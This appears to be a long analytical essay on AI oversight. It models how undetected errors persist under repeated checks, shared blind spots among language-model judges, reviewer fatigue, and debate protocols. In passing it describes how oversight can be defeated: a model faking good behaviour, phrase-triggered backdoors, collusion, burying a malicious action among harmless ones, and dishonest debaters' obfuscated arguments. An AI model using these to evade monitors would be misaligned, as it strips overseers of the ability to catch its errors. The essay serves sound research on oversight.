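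Unequal difficulty alone doesn't produce a power law. If p ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, errors differ a lot in difficulty, but none is very hard to catch, so the decline still becomes exponential. Schaeffer and colleagues prove this for any uniform distribution with a minimum above zero. The proofs discussed earlier have exponential guarantees for the same reason, since soundness keeps p above a positive minimum for every false claim.

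However, the condition for a power law is easy to meet. Any continuous density that is positive at zero gives b = 1, and one that falls to zero there can still give a steeper power law, as in the row with α = 2. After ten checks, the remaining error rate in that row is nearly the same as in the row with p between 0.1 and 0.9, but after a hundred it is about 2,000 times as high.

### Repeated attempts at maths problems

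To test the explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed data from an earlier experiment in which Pythia models made many attempts at 128 competition mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark. Pythia is a family of open language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. On each problem, the chance that all attempts failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts. The average across problems followed a power law, with an exponent that rose from 0.19 for the smallest model to 0.37 for the largest. They fit the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is close to the failure rate when failures are rare. By the fitted formula, the largest model would still fail on about 13% of the problems after 10,000 attempts at each.

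The distribution of success chances over problems had the shape near zero that the theorems require. The same link appeared in data on attempts to get AI models to break their safety rules. Llama 3 8B Instruct was the only model in that data without a heavy tail, and the only one whose curve fell faster than any power law. This exception supports the explanation, because the lack of a heavy tail accounts for the faster fall.

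Different models can find the same problems hard. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) compares Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on 128 MATH problems and finds that their solve rates correlate at 0.80. Each model solved 38 of the problems less than 5% of the time. Alternating between these two models would leave most of the tail of hard problems in place.

Schaeffer and colleagues studied repeated attempts at tasks, so applying their result to oversight is an inference. The mathematics carries over to any process with independent tries and unequal odds, but the exponents don't, because they depend on which problems are in the benchmark. The researchers suspect that people design benchmarks to include a spread of difficulty, and that curves that look like power laws attract more attention. Nobody designs an AI agent's errors to have such a spread, and their distribution of difficulty could have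 a heavier tail than that of MATH, or no tail at all.

### How unequal errors are for an overseer

There is good evidence that p varies widely in oversight tasks. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) had two AI models review scientific manuscripts containing 145 verified errors. Given only the text, Pixtral-Large found 67% of the invalid statistical claims and p-value errors, 36% of the numerical contradictions, and none of the reversed trends, where a manuscript gives the wrong direction for a trend. Qwen2.5-VL found 28%, 1% and none, respectively. If Pixtral-Large's rate for each type applied to every error of that type and repeated reviews were independent, ten reviews would miss 0.002% of the statistical errors, 1.2% of the contradictions and all the reversed trends. Neither model is current, and a stronger one would probably find more errors, but it might still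 find some types more often than others.

These rates still provide little information about the density near p = 0, because each is an average over many errors of one type, and a count of zero among a limited number of reversed trends cannot distinguish p = 0 from p = 0.1%. The same problem affects statistical models of AI judges. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) fits a Beta mixture to 52,500 verdicts from seven models, giving each item its own probability of a given verdict, much as each error above has its own p. But the judges gave at most ten verdicts per item in each setting, too few to distinguish an error they would catch one time in a hundred from one they would catch one time in ten thousand.

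The MATH results may not carry over directly to oversight, because an answer to a hard problem is not necessarily hard to check. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that AI verifiers were worse at recognising correct answers when problems were hard, often because they had made a mistake in working out the answer themselves, but their rate of rejecting wrong answers had no consistent relation to difficulty. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports a different pattern on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers had a correlation of 0.65 with difficulty. How hard an error is to catch may depend on how plausible it looks rather than how hard the problem was.

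A single average accuracy can hide variation between cases. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* also forecast results on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, where an AI verifier checked the repairs. Using separate verifier error rates for each issue, instead of one pooled rate, cut the forecast error from 5.35 to 2.74 percentage points.

False alarms make the tail a bigger problem than the formula suggests, because an overseer who also wants to pass good work can't act on every rejection. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) collected 64 AI verdicts on each candidate solution to a set of Putnam competition problems and passed a candidate only if its share of rejections stayed below a threshold. More votes gave a better estimate of each candidate's rejection probability, but they could not help with invalid solutions whose true rejection probability was below the threshold,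 so the share of invalid solutions caught levelled off.

### Finding and removing faults

A power law also appears in a software engineering result that assumes nothing about how difficulty varies. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield (1996) consider a program with N faults. Each fault causes failures at its own constant rate λ, and developers remove a fault as soon as it causes a failure. Oversight of a deployed AI system can work like this if overseers watch it in use and developers correct each fault that causes a failure. Supervision effort is then the time t that overseers have watched the system.

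A fault with rate λ survives time t with probability exp(−λt). Its contribution to the expected failure rate is therefore

λ · exp(−λt)

A fault with a high rate contributes little because developers have almost certainly removed it by then. One with a low rate probably remains, but it rarely causes a failure. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero puts the worst case in between, at λ = 1/t, where the contribution is 1/(et), with e ≈ 2.718. No fault can contribute more, whatever its rate, so N faults together contribute at most

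N/(et)

With 100 faults, the bound after 10,000 hours is about one failure every 270 hours. After 100,000 hours, it's about one every 2,700 hours.

This bound is an upper limit, which the program's actual failure rate reaches at time t only if every fault has rate 1/t. If the program has a fixed, finite list of faults, its failure rate will eventually fall below the bound exponentially fast, because even the rarest fault is likely to have appeared. But an overseer who doesn't know the rates can guarantee only the bound, which falls in inverse proportion to the observation time. Guaranteeing the aviation figure of 10^−9 failures per hour for a single fault would take about 42,000 years of observed operation, which a developer could accumulate only by running a great many copies at once.

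Bishop and Bloomfield also work out what happens if fault rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family with a shape parameter α and a scale parameter β. The expected failure rate becomes

Nαβ/(1 + βt)^(α+1)

which is a power law with exponent α + 1 for large t. The share of faults that remain falls more slowly, as (1 + βt)^(−α). The failure rate gets the better exponent because the remaining faults are the ones that seldom cause failures.

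That advantage depends on the theory's assumption that the pattern of use stays stable, which is doubtful for AI. If use is stable, a fault that rarely appears under observation is also rarely harmful afterwards. But a backdoor in a model may never appear in a year of ordinary use and then appear when an attacker enters the phrase that triggers it. The theory also assumes that fixing one fault leaves the others alone and that every fix works. If developers must see a fault d times before they can remove it, the bound grows to Nd/(et). Retraining a model to correct one behaviour can change others, so both assumptions are harder to defend for a neural network than for a conventional program.

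For conventional programs, the bound held up fairly well. In one experiment with three programs containing 31 distinct faults, most of the observed times between failures were longer than the bound required, and a faulty correction caused the worst exception. The reliability of telephone switches sometimes exceeded the bound by more than a factor of ten, but it dropped back when new switches were installed, perhaps because they used the software in new ways.

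The switches did better than the bound partly because real faults have a wide range of rates. In a later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield cite earlier research suggesting that these rates follow a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. This distribution has fewer very rare faults than any power law requires, so its residue eventually falls faster than a power law but slower than an exponential. Suppose the typical fault appears once in ten hours and one standard deviation is a factor of ten in rate. By the rule that faults with rates below 1/t survive, about 16% remain after 100 hours, 2.3% after 1,000, 0.13% after 10,000 and 0.003% after 100,000. The decline gets steeper with each tenfold increase in time, but the early part could easily be mistaken for a power law.

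### Overseers that learn from examples

A developer can train a better overseer instead of adding checks. Supervision effort is then the number m of labelled examples, and the relevant curve is a learning curve, which plots a model's error against the amount of training.

A power law can arise in a simple model. Suppose an overseer misses every error of a given type until it has seen one labelled example of that type, and catches every one afterwards. If a type makes up a share f of all errors, then after m examples drawn at random it contributes f · (1 − f)^m to the expected share of errors missed. This is the fault-removal formula again, with frequency in place of failure rate, so N types contribute at most about N/(em). If there are infinitely many types and their frequency falls as the inverse square of their rank, the missed share falls as m^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as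 many examples.

Actual learning curves can be much flatter. Toby Ord, a philosopher, works through the published curves for language models in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). In OpenAI's 2020 scaling study, a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, fell as a power law in training compute with an exponent of about 0.05, so halving the loss took about a million times as much compute. The amount of training data required grew as the 11th power of the reciprocal of the loss, so halving the loss took about 2,000 times as much data. Ord points out that this is hard to see in the usual graphs because both axes are logarithmic and cover very different ranges.

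Better algorithms can lower the miss rate without making the curve steeper. Forethought cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about three each year, and that developers use about four times as much compute each year. Together, these make effective compute grow about twelvefold a year. If an overseer's miss rate followed the exponent of 0.05, that growth would halve the miss rate every five or six years.

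These numbers show how slow improvement can be when the exponent is small, but they don't estimate how fast overseers improve. A language model's loss is an average over all kinds of text, some of it impossible to predict, and a model whose loss falls slightly may become much better at spotting a particular kind of bug. Ord says that practical benefits may grow much faster than the technical measures. A developer who expects to improve oversight by training needs to know how the overseer's miss rate falls with training, at the low miss rates that matter.

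### If failures come from a short list

All of these power laws depend on a large supply of errors that are rare or hard to catch. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Architecture of Errors* that a system may not have such a supply if it works in a bounded domain, such as reviewing contracts from one jurisdiction, where the kinds of task, tools, data sources, users and standards of acceptance are fixed. They cite ErrorAtlas, a survey that sorts failures by 83 models on 35 datasets into 17 categories. Most of the failures fall into the few most common categories. In one set of programming tasks, two types of error made up 86% of the failures.

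A short list makes it practical to build a specific remedy for each entry. Giving one system a Python interpreter raised its score on a hard arithmetic benchmark from 20.1% to 61.5%, and most of the remaining errors were misreadings of the problem. A filter that lets a model produce only grammatically valid output eliminates format errors. But a remedy for one kind of failure may not help with another. Running code and showing the model the result helped it fix syntax errors but not logic errors.

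In terms of the mixture formula, a finite list can set a minimum for p. If every error on the list has at least a chance p_min of detection per check, then

R(k) ≤ (1 − p_min)^k

and the decline is exponential. Whether this helps in practice depends on the size of p_min. Suppose that 1% of errors belong to a kind with p = 0.001 and that everything else is easy to catch. Bringing the residue from that kind down to 0.001% of all errors takes about 6,900 general checks. If someone builds a check that catches this kind half the time, ten are enough. The list is useful mainly because it tells the overseer which specialised check to build.

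Real lists may not be complete enough for this, for several reasons. Researchers chose categories such as "logic error", and two errors in the same category can differ greatly in p. In the approximation that Arbuzov and colleagues use for planning, remedies for the five most common of 17 categories remove 57% of the hard errors, and remedies for the ten most common remove 81%. Remedies for 16 would still leave about 2%, so very low failure rates require a remedy for every category.

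The rarest categories also take the most observed failures to discover. The paper assumes that the number of known categories grows at most with the logarithm of the number of failures observed. At its estimated rate, finding five more categories takes about 15 times as many failures, and finding ten more takes about 220 times as many. The estimate comes from the final counts in published surveys, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody has plotted how the count grows as failures accumulate in a fixed domain. The count could instead grow as a power law, as vocabulary does in a growing collection of text. They prove that if new kinds of failure never stop appearing, no finite set of remedies can cover every kind for a system that may face any task.

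### Spending more effort on the hardest cases

The power laws above also assume that the overseer checks every item equally often. If the overseer could tell in advance which items would have hard-to-detect errors, it could check those more often and the others less. The mixture formula determines how much this helps.

Suppose the overseer knows p for each item, meaning the chance that one check would reveal an error there if it contained one. Giving each item L/p checks leaves any error with a survival chance of at most exp(−L), since (1 − p)^(L/p) ≤ exp(−L). The average effort per item is

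L · E[1/p]

If E[1/p] is finite, the residue falls exponentially with average effort, even though the same errors would produce a power law under equal checking. For a density that behaves like p^(b−1) near zero, E[1/p] is finite whenever b is greater than 1. In the Beta case with α = β = 2, E[1/p] is 3, so reducing the residue to 0.1% takes about 21 checks per item on average, compared with 75 under equal checking. Reducing it to one in a million takes just over 40, compared with about 2,450.

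With heavier tails, there are too many very hard items to check them all thoroughly, so the overseer has to give up on some. For b below 1, the best allocation still gives a power law, but its exponent improves from b to b/(1 − b). An exponent of 0.5 becomes 1, and 0.37, the best of the Pythia results, becomes about 0.59.

The calculation requires the overseer to know how hard an error is to find before anyone has found it. The length of a proof or the unfamiliarity of a piece of code can serve as a rough guide, but such guides can be wrong about the cases that matter most. For example, 1% of errors might look as if each check has a 50% chance of catching them, when the true chance, p, is 0.001. If the plan aims for a residue of 0.1%, each of these errors gets about 14 checks, which miss nearly all of them. The residue then stays near 1%, ten times the target, until someone notices that the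 guide was wrong.

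## Why errors that every check misses set a floor

Suppose five AI models review a contract, and all of them learned about liability from textbooks that describe a rule the legislature has since repealed. If the contract relies on that rule, none of the five will flag the error, and neither will a sixth model that learned from the same textbooks, because the textbooks are a common cause of all their misses. More reviews by such models may find other errors in the contract, but they won't find this one.

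The simplest model of the problem divides errors into two groups. A share c of all errors escapes every check of the kind in use. Each check misses any other error with probability q, and these misses are independent. The residual failure rate after n checks is then

R(n) = c + (1 − c) · q^n

which is exponential decline down to a floor of c. (This c is a share of errors, unlike the rate c in exp(−cn).) With c = 1% and q = 10%, the residue is 10.9% after one check, 2.0% after two, 1.1% after three and about 1% however many checks follow. The second check removes about four fifths of what the first one left. The fifth removes less than a hundredth of what the fourth left.

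Errors in the first group have a detection chance p (the same p used for unequal difficulty) of exactly zero, though a very small p would have nearly the same effect.

An overseer can't determine c by comparing the results of similar checks. Suppose there are 1,000 errors, with c and q as above. Two checks find 891 errors each, including 802 that both find. If the checks were independent, that overlap would imply 891 × 891/802, or about 990 errors in total. The two checks have found 980 between them, so 20 remain, but the estimate implies only ten. After a third check, 11 remain and the estimate implies one. To learn about the ten errors that all these checks miss, someone has to plant errors of that type or use a different kind of check.

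### When agreement becomes suspicious

Even a tiny c can make a calculation that assumes independence badly wrong. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from cryptography, where software often has to confirm that a large number is prime. One round of the Rabin–Miller test rejects a composite (non-prime) number with probability at least 3/4, so k rounds accept it with probability at most 4^−k. Sixty-four rounds lower that bound to 2^−128, a level cryptographers consider acceptable.

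But the test runs on a physical computer, whose memory sometimes fails. Gunn and his co-authors assume that the program contains at least one bit that, if flipped, makes it accept every composite number. Using Google's data on memory errors, they estimate that this bit flips with probability 2.6 × 10^−13 in a month. Call that probability p_f. The chance of accepting a composite number becomes

4^−k · (1 − p_f) + p_f

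which is the common-cause formula with q = 1/4 and c = p_f. About 21 rounds are enough to get close to the floor, and the other 43 achieve almost nothing. Ignoring the memory fault underestimates the chance of a false acceptance by a factor of more than 2^80, or about 10^24. This figure depends on the assumption about the single bit and on memory without error correction. With a simple parity check on the memory ten times a second, the floor falls to about 2^−108, and stronger error-correcting codes practically remove it.

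A hidden fault can also make unanimous evidence less convincing. In another example from Gunn and colleagues, a witness at a fair police line-up picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. One line-up in a hundred is so badly run that each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, the probability of guilt is about 94% after three witnesses all pick the suspect, but only about 59% after ten do. Ten witnesses this unreliable would rarely all agree in a fair line-up, so their agreement suggests that the line-up was biased.

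The same can happen with AI monitors that raise false alarms. Suppose each of 50 monitors wrongly objects to 10% of good work, and there is a 1% chance that a fault in their shared software makes them all approve everything. If the software works and the monitors err independently, all 50 approve good work only about 0.5% of the time. After a unanimous approval, the software is therefore about twice as likely to be faulty as working. In the prime-number test, by contrast, confidence only levels off, because real primes pass every round.

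### Programs written separately

Software engineers once hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program, all the versions run on each input, and the majority output wins. Knight and Leveson tested for this independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. In 1984, the researchers ran every version on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million.

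The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and only four failed on more than one test in a thousand. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. Three or more failed together on 704 tests, when fewer than one would be expected under independence, and eight failed together on two tests.

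Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers when the computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing removes individual slips and leaves shared misconceptions.

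The experiment is good evidence against independent failures, but it does not show that a floor exists. No more than eight of the 27 versions ever failed together, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right on every test. Knight and Leveson accept that using more versions might achieve the required reliability. They also warn that the result may not extend beyond this one small program. Supporters of the method have argued that stricter development rules can restore independence.

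### How often language models make the same mistake

Language models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so we might expect them to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although nobody had announced any connection between them.

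A tempting wrong option could explain part of this agreement, because it would attract even models that had nothing in common. The reason makes little difference for oversight, since an error tempting enough to fool every reviewer still gets through.

Measurements of panels show how little the extra members add. If k judges have equally large errors and each pair has correlation ρ, their average is as informative as that of

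k_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between nine AI judges, which makes them worth 2.18 independent ones. As k grows, k_eff approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand judges with this correlation would be worth fewer than 2.6. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51. Changing the model family, the style of the prompt or the random seed used in training did not get rid of the shared errors, and adding a second seed raised the effective number by only 0.11.

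The effective number describes how well averaging cancels errors, but the count of unanimous mistakes is more useful for estimating the share of errors that everyone misses. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. No rule for combining their verdicts could have identified those mistakes. The true floor could be lower, because a tenth judge might have been right about some of the items and a few of the reference answers might be wrong.

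Depending on how an overseer combines verdicts, it can miss far more errors than those that every check misses. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. All 15 failed on only 1.6% of the questions, but a majority vote was wrong on 15.7%, compared with 9.5% for the best single model. Letting any one model's objection block an answer would have exposed most of the majority's mistakes, but it would also have raised many false alarms.

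Errors are even more strongly correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. By the formula above, any number of such models would be equivalent to at most 1.3 independent forecasters, while a large group of people would be equivalent to between three and ten. The comparison may overstate the difference a little, because an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, and the human figures come from other questions.

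Kim and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the curve flattens as the number of checks grows. Up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been independent. Some of these applicants were probably unsuitable, and 20 good reviewers should agree about them, so the 20% isn't a rate of shared error. But it shows how quickly additional models can stop adding different judgments.

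### Whether better models share more mistakes

In the same study, more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after controlling for developer, architecture and model size. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from two models' accuracies and counts different wrong answers as disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Agreement on this measure rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

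Both studies used mainly multiple-choice questions and models available by 2025, and neither establishes why the overlap grows or whether shared errors become more common in absolute terms. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of questions and share half of their errors, so both are wrong on 10%. If better versions are each wrong on 5% and share 80% of their errors, both are wrong on only 4%. The floor has fallen, but the second model now catches a fifth of the first model's errors, down from half.

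The overlap is particularly harmful when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues found that a model judge overrates less accurate models, because it marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer itself. Goel and colleagues found that nine judges grading written answers gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. The correlation between similarity and score remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for the graded model's accuracy. An overseer's average miss rate across all sorts of errors may therefore understate how often it misses errors made by a model like itself, even without deliberate collusion.

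### Alignment techniques that fail under the same conditions

Developers often plan to combine several safety techniques so that if one fails, another still works. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that this depends heavily on the techniques failing independently, since ten techniques that always fail together protect no better than one.

They examine seven techniques and seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Reinforcement learning from human feedback turns out to be vulnerable to five of the conditions:

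- very large or sudden jumps in capability
- an AI system that learns early in training to fake good behaviour
- training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, that makes a model misbehave much more broadly
- tasks on which judging an answer is about as hard as producing one
- good behaviour in training that does not carry over to new situations.

Two related techniques are replacing human feedback with AI feedback and training a strong model on a weaker model's judgements. Both have all five of these weaknesses and are also vulnerable to collusion between AI systems. Using all three techniques together would therefore add little protection against these conditions.

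Debate and representation engineering make a better pair. Representation engineering finds and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai think debate could expose a model that might fool representation engineering by faking good behaviour. Representation engineering, unlike debate, doesn't require that judging an answer be easier than producing one. But both could fail if good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

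These entries are all the two researchers' own judgements, which they call exploratory and highly uncertain. Two techniques that share a condition also may not fail with the same probability when it occurs. The analysis is more useful for choosing which combinations to test than for estimating c.

### Human overseers

Human checks lose some of their independence from a language model when people see the model's answer first, even though people don't learn from the same data. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked people to judge answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4 on subjects they knew little about. The participants knew that the model was right most of the time, but not always. In one of the two studies, they read its answers and then researched the claims online. They became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. Guidance from the model on how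 to do the research didn't help overall.

An online search should bring in new evidence, but someone who already expects an answer to be right may look for pages that support it. The other study tested a remedy in which half of the 192 participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. This improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, but not overall.

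Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model did better than either alone. They found that the people had probably contributed knowledge the model lacked. If so, the human check helped because it drew on different information, and this advantage shrinks as models learn more.

Tiredness can make matters worse than a floor, because q may rise as a reviewer does more checks. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a person who approves or rejects the actions of a coding agent. An AI guard scores 125 actions for risk and sends those above a threshold to the reviewer. The reviewer's reliability after ℓ reviews is

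r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

so the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first C reviews, then loses two percentage points with each further review until only 20% reliability is left. The table gives the results for three values of C.

| Reviews before fatigue begins (C) | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the guard sends everything |
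|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The guard's own mistakes get through when too few actions are sent to the reviewer, but the reviewer tires when too many are, so beyond a certain point more human oversight reduces safety. Turan makes clear that this conclusion comes from the assumed formula, not from data on people. Sending everything could be safest if the reviewer tired more slowly or if colleagues took over after every 25 reviews. The miss rates are also high because the actions were deliberately difficult for the guard.

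In the same model, an attacker can exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. With C = 25 and a guard that sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions give the attack a 40% chance of success. If the guard sends only 26%, the attack fails until there are about 100 harmless actions.

### Using a different kind of check

The floor c depends on the kind of check, so adding a different kind can lower it. In the contract example, a sixth model with the same training wouldn't help, but a program that looks up each cited rule in the current statute book would find the error. Running an agent's code can reveal faults that look harmless when read. Access to a model's internal activations might reveal an intention that its written reasoning leaves out. According to Knight and Leveson, hardware engineers already work this way, studying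 how components fail together and changing the designs to prevent it rather than relying on separate designs to differ by chance.

Choosing a less similar language model may also help, although the evidence is less encouraging. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by compressing pairs of their answers together. Answers with similar patterns compress better together than separately. On ten unrelated benchmarks, the least similar pairs of models had about half as much overlap in their mistakes, beyond what chance would produce, as the most similar pairs (0.086 versus 0.167).

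Differences in what the answers meant did not predict how much two models' failures overlapped, and the overlap was about 0.14 at both ends of the range. Two models can write about different things and still share blind spots. Tieman and Markou report an association, so training models to write differently might not have the same effect. Even the most different pairs failed together more often than expected by chance.

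The common-cause formula shows when a different check is worth more than further similar ones. Suppose an overseer has already done m similar checks. The new check finds a share d of the errors that all of these miss, and it misses any other error with the usual probability q. The two options leave

ten more similar checks: c + (1 − c) · q^(m+10)

one different check: c(1 − d) + (1 − c) · q^(m+1)

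Since q^(m+10) is negligible, the different check leaves less if

d > [(1 − c)/c] · q^(m+1)

The table uses c = 1% and q = 10% again.

| Similar checks already done | Residue now | After ten more similar checks | After one different check with d = 50% | Smallest d at which the different check wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 99% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 10% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 1% |

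After one check, most of the remaining errors are ordinary misses, and repeating the check is a good way to remove them. After two checks, a different check that finds just over a tenth of the shared errors is better than ten more similar ones, so it would be worth using even if it took ten times as much effort as a similar check.

Adding a single different check leaves a new floor at c(1 − d), which repeating that check may not lower. To lower the floor further, the overseer needs more kinds of check. If each new kind finds half of the shared errors that the others have missed, ten new kinds bring a floor of 1% down to about 0.001%. The floor again falls exponentially, but with the number of kinds, and each new kind may take considerable work to invent. The decline also stops if all the kinds share a weakness. In Dung and Mai's analysis, six of the seven techniques could fail when good behaviour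 in training does not carry over to new situations, so using all six together might not protect against that.

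## Whether hard judgements can be split into checkable steps

Repeated checks reduce failures only if each one does better than chance at catching the error. A reviewer who has to judge a large program or a long research report as a whole may not do better than chance. Researchers therefore hope to split hard judgements into steps small enough for a person to check, and then combine the answers. This works only if the steps are easier to judge than the whole and someone knows what the answers imply together. Small chances of error in each step can also add up to a large chance of error overall.

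### How errors accumulate

Suppose an argument has m steps, all of which must be right. Let e be the chance that a given step contains an error that its checks miss. The chance that at least one such error survives in the whole argument is at most

m · e

whether or not the errors are independent. An overseer who checks every step is no more likely to miss a particular flaw because the argument is long, but a longer argument has more places for flaws.

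To keep the failure rate of the whole argument at a fixed target, e must fall in proportion to 1/m. As in the earlier calculation for rising capability, each step then needs (ln m)/c extra checks under exponential decline, or m^(1/b) times the effort under a power law. In the table below, the target failure rate for the whole argument is 1%, and e is 10% after the first check of a step.

| How e falls with checks | Checks if there is one step | Checks per step if there are 1,000 | Total for 1,000 steps |
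|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, halving per check | 5 | 15 | 15,000 |
| Power law, b = 1 | 10 | 10,000 | 10 million |
| Power law, b = 0.5 | 100 | 100 million | 100 billion |

A floor on e is an even bigger problem. If e cannot go below 0.1%, the bound exceeds 1% for any argument with more than ten steps. With e at 0.1%, 1,000 steps and independent errors, the chance that at least one error survives is 63%.

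Wrong objections also accumulate. If reviewers independently object to 1% of sound steps, a sound argument with 1,000 steps has less than one chance in 20,000 of passing without an objection.

Debate can narrow 1,000 steps to one in three stages if every part splits into ten, but the opponent has to know which part to choose each time.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, and reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often build an argument whose flaw the opponent cannot find. They call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, so at least one step must be wrong, but neither knows which one, and the argument is too large to search.

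Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a published number with 617 digits. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater defending the claim that it is prime picks a number X and says that it has no prime factor below X and none above X. The opponent knows that at least one of these two statements is false. If the opponent could always tell which, repeating the procedure would reveal a factor, and nobody knows how to find one for a number this large. The dishonest debater can keep splitting each range into smaller ones, and almost every range the judge checks will contain no factor, as the debater said.

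Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is hard. They were more worried by physics problems, such as ones about an iceberg and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied. The debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it's wrong. The debater argues that this claim supports the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many rounds, a debater with a wrong answer has many false but plausible claims to build on.

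Honest arguments can look very similar to obfuscated ones. In one argument for a correct answer, less than half of the tree contained around 30 claims, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of an individual claim to favour the honest side. An opponent can say that such an argument must have a flaw somewhere, which is what an honest debater says about an obfuscated argument. Barnes and Christiano had no way to distinguish the two cases, though they did not prove that none exists.

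If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false and nobody can guess which, a debate that follows a random path reaches it one time in 1,000. For an argument with m steps, the chance that one debate exposes the flaw, which is the p used earlier for errors of unequal difficulty, is 1/m. The dishonest debater chooses m and can therefore make p as close to zero as they like, so no single exponential bound on the failure rate of repeated debates covers every false argument.

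Barnes and Christiano conclude that overseers can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be right unless it contains many flaws. They believe many important decisions have no such argument to support them.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a newer form of debate that lets an honest debater win without finding the flaw. One model, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, only gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim, states whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn. At the end, a person judges a claim small enough to settle directly. The prover is rewarded if the estimator's probabilities turn out to be inconsistent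 with each other or with the human verdict, and the prover predicted the direction of the error.

Suppose the prover claims that a program works and divides it into ten modules. Both models can detect that there is a bug, but neither can locate it. The estimator gives each module a 10% chance of being the single faulty one, which is consistent with its estimate that the program as a whole doesn't work. Whichever module the prover picks will be faulty about 10% of the time, so the prover gains nothing on average by disputing the figure. If the prover splits that module into ten parts, the estimator gives each part a 1% chance of being faulty. In the older form of debate, the estimator would have had to name the faulty module.

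But a dishonest estimator can use the same answer against a program that works. The prover knows that all ten modules are sound and can pick one to prove the estimator wrong. However, the estimate is off by only ten percentage points, and by only one point at the next stage. Dividing the doubt among many subclaims makes each estimate nearly right. The protocol therefore needs a condition called ρ-stability. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion drawn from them must be wrong with probability at most ρ · ε, however the errors are related.

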